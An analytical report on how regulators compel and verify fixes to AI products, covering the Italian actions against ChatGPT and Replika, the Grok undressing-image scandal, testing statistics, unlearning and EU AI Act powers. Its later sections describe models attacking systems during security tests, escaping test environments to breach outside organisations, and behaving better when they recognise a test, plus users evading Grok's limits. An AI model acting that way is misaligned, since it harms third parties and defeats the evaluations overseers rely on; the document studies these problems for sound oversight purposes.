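On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's Garante banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. According to PPC Land, its emergency order cited the breach, the lack of an age check, and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis for using the data and its openness with users. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy.

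On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, most of them by the end of the month. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its training on their data, and ask users their age. It had to stop claiming that it needed the data to perform a contract, and rely on consent or a legitimate interest instead. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

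ChatGPT came back on 28 April, 29 days after the ban. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, introduced an opt-out from training and added an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes all three changes to the ban.

OpenAI had good reason to hurry. The ban immediately shut it out of the whole Italian market, and other bans could have followed because authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were opening their own investigations. The conditions took little work to meet, since they mostly required text, a form and a question about age.

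A child could get past the age check by lying, because new users typed in a date of birth and existing users in Italy clicked a button to confirm that they were old enough or had a parent's permission. The Garante had asked for a stronger system by the end of September 2023. OpenAI also kept training its models on personal data, though people could now object.

The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the media campaign. ChatGPT had returned before the campaign was due, so the Garante had given up its strongest sanction before OpenAI met every condition.

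### Why a Rome court annulled the fine

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run another media campaign, this one for six months. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without identifying a legal basis, given people too little information, lacked an age check and failed to report the March 2023 breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

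OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign order after considering only one of them, that the Garante no longer had authority over the case when it made its decision. The court published its reasoning on 28 May, and PPC Land has reported on it.

1. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no establishment in the European Economic Area. Every national authority could therefore act for its own residents, and the Garante was entitled to impose the ban.
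2. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023. On 15 February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority.
3. Under an opinion that the European Data Protection Board adopted in 2019, a case moves to the new lead authority if the firm gains or moves its main establishment while the case is pending. Only a final decision prevents the move.
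4. The Garante made its final decision more than eight months after Ireland took over, so it should have passed the case to Dublin.

The Garante argued that the system of lead authorities covers only continuing breaches, and that the breaches at ChatGPT's launch were already over. The court replied that judges would then have to examine a breach to decide who was allowed to examine it. The Garante also relied on the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs that act. The court thought this did not help, because only the facts had changed, not the law. It added that other European authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

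Under the rule, a firm that expects to lose a case can move it by opening an office in another country before the authority decides. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives, and the company had founded the Irish subsidiary six days before the ban. The rule also has a reasonable defence, since a firm needs to know which authority is in charge, and the date of a final decision is easier to establish than the date a breach ended. An authority can keep its case by deciding sooner, and the Garante had more than ten months between the ban and the Irish recognition.

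No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. That question now falls to Ireland, and PPC Land notes that the Rome court did not address whether or when Ireland would take it up. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante's decision was the only final one in Europe about the period when generative AI reached the public. Other AI companies could reasonably conclude that they are unlikely to pay a fine for a careless launch.

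OpenAI made its changes in April 2023, 18 months before the fine, and the annulment didn't reverse them. The ban produced nearly all the visible results in this case.

### What Ireland obtained without fines

Ireland's commission has also persuaded AI developers to change their plans without issuing a final decision. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI models on public posts by adults in Europe. It resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output.

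In August 2024 the commission went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on the public posts of EU users. X agreed to a permanent halt, and the case ended the following month. The wider issue remained unresolved, and in April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that companies would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is plausible, although nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. The Forum also points out that a negotiated change improves one company's practice but sets no precedent, so other companies learn little about what the law requires.

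### Were Replika's age checks fixed?

Replika, which the American company Luka presents as a virtual friend, resembles the invented companion chatbot whose company had to keep sexual content from children. On 2 February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT ban, the Garante barred Luka from using the data of people in Italy. Press reports and the Garante's own tests had shown that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. Replika gave children replies unsuitable for their age and did not block users who said they were minors. The Garante also rejected a contract as the legal ground for using children's data, because children in Italy cannot make a valid contract of this kind.

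In June 2023 the Garante suspended the ban on condition that Luka took steps including checking users' ages. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million, mainly for its practices at the time of the ban, when it had no age check, no properly identified legal ground and an inadequate privacy notice. The Garante also retested the app and concluded that Luka's new age verification was still deficient in several respects.

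Luka introduced age checks between the ban and the fine, but they only partly fixed the problem, and the Garante took more than two years after the ban to announce that they fell short. Once the Garante had suspended the ban, Luka could serve Italian users again whether or not the checks worked well. An earlier retest, with the threat of reinstating the ban, would have given the company more reason to improve them.

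The Garante could decide this case itself because Luka had no establishment in the EU. It fined Luka a third as much as it fined OpenAI, and Luka could not use the argument that won OpenAI's appeal. The Garante also opened a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

### How X restricted Grok in stages

In late December 2025 Musk announced that people could use Grok to edit images posted on X. Users soon asked it to undress people in photographs. Grok produced and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. At an average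 of roughly 270,000 images a day, even a few days' delay affected many people.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026. On 9 January X limited Grok's image editing to paying users. Those users could still undress people in images, and Grok's website remained free to everyone, according to Futurism. Malaysia and Indonesia cut off access to Grok two days later.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block applied worldwide, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and X also stopped Grok from generating new images of this kind where they are illegal. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had blocked Grok, restored access.

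X made these changes within nine days of Ofcom's first contact, before any regulator had issued a final order. It was under investigation, but it also faced public anger and blocks in several countries, so it is uncertain how much Ofcom contributed to the changes.

### Who found that Grok still produced the images

The Guardian tested the new limits at once and reported on 16 January that it could still use Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post the videos on X.

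In the most systematic test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent reported the results in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

| Dates of test | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
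| 14–16 January 2026 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January 2026 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the earlier test, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Reuters could not tell whether the lower share in late January was due to a change to Grok or to chance. The reporters did find that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing images in large numbers, so the block had worked where the abuse was most visible.

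ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. This suggests that xAI could have built much stronger limits with existing methods, and that the gaps came from its own product choices.

Some later news coverage makes it easy to mistake Reuters's results for Ofcom's. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026), which covers Ofcom's October update, mentions "investigative findings" that Grok was still generating such images. Those findings closely match the tests that Reuters ran in January and published in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Ofcom has published no such finding.

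Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online abuse, tested Grok next. It wrote to xAI and X in February, got no answer and sued. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they rejected any suggestion that Grok could produce non-consensual intimate images of real people. On 9 March, the day it met the lawyers, Offlimits used Grok to make a video that undressed a real man from a photograph. Grok did not check whether he had consented.

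The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the companies' defence. The companies claimed that Grok could not produce sexual images of children, but also that nobody could guarantee full compliance. Their list of safeguards covered Grok inside X and on its website but apparently not the separate app. They had repeated Offlimits' requests and reported that Grok inside X refused them, but they had not tested requests that mentioned children's ages, because the law prohibits it. This prohibition is a real obstacle for a company checking its own safeguards, but it also left them without evidence that Grok could not produce such images.

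On 26 March the judge prohibited xAI from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaks these rules. The two companies and X's Irish subsidiary each face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge said they would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as they claimed.

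The order came 50 days after Offlimits' first letter, much faster than any regulator's decision on Grok. Because these were interim proceedings, Offlimits only had to show reasonable doubt about the safeguards. The order also requires a result, so xAI cannot satisfy it by listing new filters. But each penalty reaches its maximum after 100 days, so delay beyond that point adds no further penalty under this order.

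In June, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, some of them photorealistic, on Grok's image service. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users got around the limits by describing scenes indirectly, and that some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Images still online may be old, so the Reuters and Offlimits tests are better evidence of what Grok would do on a given day. Around the same time, Canada's privacy commissioner said he had seen no evidence yet that the new limits worked.

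### What Ofcom has found

Ofcom announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok on 17 February, to run in February and March. In a behavioural audit, the regulator uses the product and records what happens. Ofcom's researchers used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The audit could have supplied the official evidence that the press tests could not, but Ofcom did not mention it in its October update on the case. In August, Ofcom ran another behavioural audit, which covered X, Instagram, Facebook and Telegram.

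The Online Safety Act covers only services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could therefore investigate the spread of Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. That left part of the problem outside Ofcom's powers, because xAI's separate app and website were among the routes that the blocks on X did not clearly close.

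On 14 October Ofcom reported that a fault in X's age checks let accounts not verified as adult see pornography, under certain conditions, that X was supposed to hide from them. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then decided not to pursue the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, though it made no finding on whether X had complied and may return to them. It is now focusing on whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

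According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the age-check fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the case. X's quick repair resembles the response of German website owners who received messages about a specific fault. It is little evidence of whether X has dealt with the sexualised images. By October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on the images. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue.

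### The European Commission's inquiry and the lawsuits

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU, including the spread of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X could break the law by launching the feature without a proper risk assessment, even if it blocked every harmful image afterwards.

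The case remained open in early December, when the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law against child sexual abuse material, they have little hope of enforcing it against content whose harm is disputed. The argument has merit, but the Commission has not been unusually slow, since its earlier decision against X took two years.

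Meanwhile, individuals and American states have gone to court. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company, SpaceX (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). SpaceX had told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some about Grok. That is about 15 times the maximum the three companies could owe under the Amsterdam order.

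### Comparing the three cases

| | ChatGPT | Replika | Grok images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators demanded | Italy banned the use of Italians' data, then set conditions for lifting the ban | Italy banned the use of Italians' data, then set conditions that included age checks | Ofcom asked X for an explanation and then opened an investigation |
| What the firm changed | Privacy notice, training opt-out, age question | Introduced age checks | Limited editing to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
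| Time to the change | 29 days after the ban | Under five months from the ban to its suspension | 4 days after Ofcom's first contact for the paying-user limit, 9 days for the block |
| What later checks found | The Garante found that OpenAI had not run the media campaign | The Garante found that the age checks were still deficient in 2025 | Reuters and Offlimits still obtained sexualised images between January and March 2026 |
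| Regulator's final decision | €15 million fine, which a court annulled | €5 million fine | None by early December 2026 |

X moved fastest, but independent testers soon found serious gaps in its fix, so speed is a poor sign of a complete fix. A company under public pressure can close the most visible route in a few days, but finding the others takes longer and attracts less attention. Grok was available through an account on X, a button beside images, a website and an app, and a limit on one did not necessarily apply to the others.

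The commercial cost of the fix seems to explain some of the differences. OpenAI could add a notice and an opt-out without making ChatGPT less attractive. An age check that children cannot easily defeat costs more because it also puts off adults who do not want to prove their age. OpenAI and Luka both began with weak checks. Permissiveness was part of xAI's product. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, and the restriction of 9 January briefly limited image editing to paying users. The attorneys general allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

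These are only three cases, and all of them attracted unusual publicity. They fit the deterrence model fairly well, because the Italian bans hurt each firm immediately and lasted until it acted, while the fines came much later. But the Garante suspended both bans before it knew whether the firm had finished the work. In Luka's case, it later retested the age checks and published its conclusion. Without that test, the company's new checks could have been mistaken for a full fix.

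## How can a regulator tell whether an AI system has been fixed?

An age check like Replika's is fairly simple to test because it either stops a child or lets the child through, but a chatbot's messages to the child afterwards are harder to test.

Suppose that after the deadline, the authority in the invented chatbot case opens another account posing as a twelve-year-old, sends the same messages and gets a refusal. The company may have fixed the problem, but there are several other possible explanations.

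### Why a model is harder to check than a web page

An official who checks a cookie banner by counting the clicks sees much the same banner as the next visitor. But a chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same message can produce a refusal today and the forbidden content tomorrow. Small changes in wording can also change the response, and people can phrase a request in countless ways.

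One model may reach the public through several products, as Grok did, so fixing one product can leave the problem in the others. Many developers also sell model access to other companies, which build products with their own settings.

The company may also have left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found a filter hiding a fault when it examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One test measures whether a model will help someone evade the safety screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. The model refused every time with OpenAI's full safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% of requests with the biology filter off. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them without a filter.

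The new model had lost a protection that the old one had, and an ordinary user could not have noticed. The loss mattered because people can sometimes trick a filter, and a developer may switch it off for trusted customers. SecureBio reported the problem four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filter off.

### What the company can change

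An output filter is separate software that checks requests or replies and blocks the harmful ones. A company can add one quickly, but the model can still produce harmful content for anyone who gets past it. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems.

The company can also change the instructions it places before every conversation, usually out of users' sight. This is quick too, but a model doesn't follow instructions as reliably as ordinary software follows code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident at AISI in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a security test. When they simulated the situation and added a section to the model's working notes telling it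 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A company would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

Retraining changes the model itself, usually by rewarding it for the right responses, so the change carries over to every product that uses the new version. But a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. SecureBio also tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards of either kind, and it scored 69.8% on the screening task. New versions can also be less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it found this problem in its newest models and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

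Withdrawal means switching off the feature or the whole model. It's the easiest fix to check, but people who have downloaded the model keep their copies, and the company may bring the feature back.

| Fix | What stays in place | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | A model that can still produce the content | Tests of every product that uses the model, with reworded requests |
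| Instruction change | The same model, which may not always obey | Many repeated tests, including long conversations and attempts to talk the model out of the rule |
| Retraining | Often the underlying ability | Tests with the filter off, repeated after each update |
| Withdrawal | Copies that other people hold | Failed attempts to reach the feature by every route, and a list of customers who had access |

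### How many tests are enough?

If an AI system fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A regulator that runs 300 tests and sees no failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests when none of them fail.

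| True failure rate | Chance that 300 tests find nothing | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Failures per day at a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99.97% | about 3 million | 1 |

A product that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass a 300-test inspection about three times in four and still produce 1,000 failures a day. The last column assumes that every request is of the kind tested. If only 2% of requests are of that kind, a 1% failure rate means 200 failures a day instead of 10,000.

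Requiring zero failures can also be unfair to the company. If an order allows a failure rate of up to 1%, a product with a 0.1% failure rate would still fail a 300-test inspection about one time in four. A longer inspection that allows some failures works better. If the authority ran 3,000 tests and allowed 20 failures, a product with a 1% failure rate would pass only about one time in 30, while the better product would almost always pass.

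This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users do. Sending ten messages 30 times each reveals less than sending 300 different messages. Some users keep trying until something works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a test for this, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks.

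Comparing results from before and after a fix takes still more data. Grok's failure rate in the Reuters tests fell from 82% to 67% in two weeks. With so few requests, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, the reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round.

A regulator should also keep its own test results from before the fix, with the date and the version of the product. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures published at launch. It also corrected some of GPT-6 Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the tests wrongly.

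### When a model recognises the test

A test is useful only if the product behaves the same way when the public uses it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only during those tests. An AI model may behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search this text for signs that the model has recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, who quotes the finding, expects later versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach.

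Järviniemi and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared eight models. They put the models through 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not tell how much of this improvement was real, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that suspicion in only 2% of runs.

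Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in 20% of cases otherwise. The old version recognises 10% of tests and the new version 90%. The measured failure rate falls from 18% to 2%, but the rate in ordinary use is still 20%.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. In OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, the rate fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, but a regulator that saw only OpenAI's comparison would have concluded that the problem was solved.

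A regulator can learn little about whether a system has been fixed by asking the model. In the recreated incident, most of the models tested often went ahead with the attack even though, when asked separately about the same circumstances, they said it would harm real people. Similarly, a chatbot may correctly explain why it must protect children and still fail to protect them.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 described the real people it was attacking as simulated. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a clean result.

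Regulators can make tests harder for AI systems to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably tell apart from real use. This takes care, because small clues can reveal who is running the test. In another AISI experiment, an AI agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name and who was operating it, despite measures to prevent this.

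Records of real use avoid the problem and also help reveal rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests would appear about ten times a day in a system that handles a million requests daily. Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. But a regulator would need the company's cooperation to do this, and users' conversations are private.

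A model's ability to recognise tests is probably a smaller problem for simple consumer products. An official posing as a twelve-year-old can send the same messages as a real child from an ordinary account, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only long security exercises and do not claim that their results apply elsewhere.

### Orders to delete a model

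Sometimes the problem is the data used to train a model. If a firm trained a model on photographs it had no right to use, it keeps much of their value after deleting them because it still has the model. The FTC has therefore ordered several firms to delete the models too.

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the pictures and the face recognition models built with them.
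- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. In 2022 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete data it had collected without parents' permission, along with any algorithms derived from it.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete customers' images and any models built with them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

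These orders make unlawful data less profitable because the firm loses both the data and what it built with it. The loss can still be small. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new model that used none of the app's data.

Verifying deletion depends largely on the firm, because testing the public product cannot prove that a file no longer exists. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. This gives the signer a strong reason to be truthful, but it does not show an outsider that no copy survives on a backup or an engineer's laptop. An outside assessor, like those the FTC uses for privacy programmes, could check storage records, interview engineers and list every product and customer that had received the model.

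Deleting a large general model because of one part of its training data would be far more costly, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular data, which they call machine unlearning. The surest method is to train the model again without the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 parts, removing one person's record means retraining only one of the 20 models. But if 100 people scattered at random through the data ask for deletion at once, almost all the models need retraining. The firm also has to build the system this way from the start.

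Methods that use less computing than retraining adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data, but this is difficult to verify. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that different sets of data can produce the same model. An inspector therefore can't prove from the model alone that the firm removed somebody's data, and has to examine the firm's procedure. Verification then depends on the firm's records, much as it does with a privacy programme.

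Unlearning can also aim to remove a dangerous ability. Tests are more useful here, but the removal may be shallow. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a model further on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that a leading method had supposedly removed. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better. In October 2026 AISI found this effective for biological models that anyone can download, but not necessarily durable if somebody trains them further. A regulator that relies on either method should repeat its tests after some extra training, at least if outsiders can obtain the model.

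### Why AI products are still easier to test than data handling

Despite these difficulties, an AI product is in one way easier to check than a firm's handling of personal data, because anyone with an account can test it. Nobody outside Clearview can look through its database to see whether it has deleted a particular face, but Reuters and Offlimits both showed from outside that Grok's new limits were failing. Such tests can prove that a fault exists, though even thousands of clean results can't prove that it has been fixed.

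Tests are also cheap. If each request costs two cents and a person needs a minute to judge each reply, three thousand tests would cost $60 in fees and take 50 hours of work. Software could do much of the judging. The authority can therefore repeat the tests after every update and run them on competitors' products. It can also publish the results so researchers and journalists can check them.

Outsiders can't test everything. The law prohibits them from trying to generate sexual images of children, and a company can block accounts that it suspects of testing. They also usually see only the finished product, with its filter on. An audit like Ofcom's works well for finding out what users receive, but a regulator can learn what a model would do without its filter, as SecureBio did, only if the developer gives it access.

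## What can AI regulators order, and can they follow it up?

A regulator can find out what a model does without its filter only if the developer cooperates or the law lets the regulator demand access. The European Commission has had that power since 2 August 2026. American states have mostly passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and the UK relies on regulators that predate modern chatbots.

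A regulator can check whether a firm has published a required document by looking for it, but publishing it may not change the product. A duty to change how a system behaves is harder to check but more useful if the firm obeys it.

### EU powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for the products built on them. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

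The first group of duties is mostly paperwork. The duty to reduce risk can require real changes, but the Act leaves the developer much of the judgement about how far to go.

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its main powers in *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
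3. It can request measures, which range from meeting the paperwork duties to reducing a risk, restricting sales or recalling the model.
4. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a requested measure, refusing access and giving misleading answers can each lead to a fine.

The testing power is strong on paper. Detailed rules took effect on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. Testers can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers are doing. When it picks outside experts, it considers whether they have had a contract with the developer, looking back at least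 12 months. In FTC privacy cases, by contrast, the firm proposes and pays the assessor.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That condition does not apply when it requests compliance with the documentation duties or the restriction or recall of a model, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate. In an urgent case, the Commission might therefore find it easier to keep a model off the market than to order a specific repair. If there is a risk of serious harm, it can keep the model off the market temporarily even before it opens formal proceedings.

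The AI Act's rules for model developers deal with follow-up better than the GDPR does. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the measures do not work, if the developer breaks its commitments, or if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. But Articles 92 and 93 do not require anyone to repeat the tests after a fix. The Commission also has no clear power to charge a developer for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in a sentence about calculating amounts, but the only penalties it lists are fines.

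### EU powers over AI products

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted this summer, gave the AI Office stronger tools for some products. According to *Article 75* in the Commission's edition, the office alone supervises most products built on the provider's own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The company in the invented chatbot case would answer to the AI Office if it used its own model and to a national authority if it rented someone else's.

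Having a single supervisor avoids the problem that ended Italy's case against OpenAI, which gained a new lead authority before the decision. A national authority can still ask the AI Office to look into one of these products, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.

The office can order a firm to comply within a set period, and the firm must then describe what it has done. If the firm misses the deadline, the office can charge it up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c*. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion would owe up to about €1.37 million a day, far more than the €100,000 a day that CNIL threatened Google with, or up to €500 million over a year. In the earlier example of a practice worth €100 million a year, the maximum penalty would exceed the gain for any company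 with a turnover above €2 billion.

The EU's general rules on product safety checks also let the AI Office obtain products under a false identity. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a test account posing as a twelve-year-old.

Not all of the duties apply yet. The dates in the table come from the Commission, the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

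| Date | What starts | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission could not yet enforce | Mostly publish and report, plus risk reduction for advanced models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model rules and of existing bans, such as on harmful manipulation; chatbots must tell users that they are AI | Both |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems designed to produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Change behaviour |
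| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, education, biometrics and migration | Both |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Both |

The December ban covers what its supporters usually call undressing tools. Because xAI develops both Grok and the model behind it, the AI Office should be able to examine the standalone app that Ofcom said it could not investigate.

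### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The first serious test of these powers concerns models that were still in development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

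On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

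The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model or product goes on the market. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell, who considers it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one that its developer has put into service. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the academic Gianmarco Gori makes the related point that the Act is a law about products, so its main concepts concern putting something on the market.

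An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission has also said that the duties to assess and reduce risk last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

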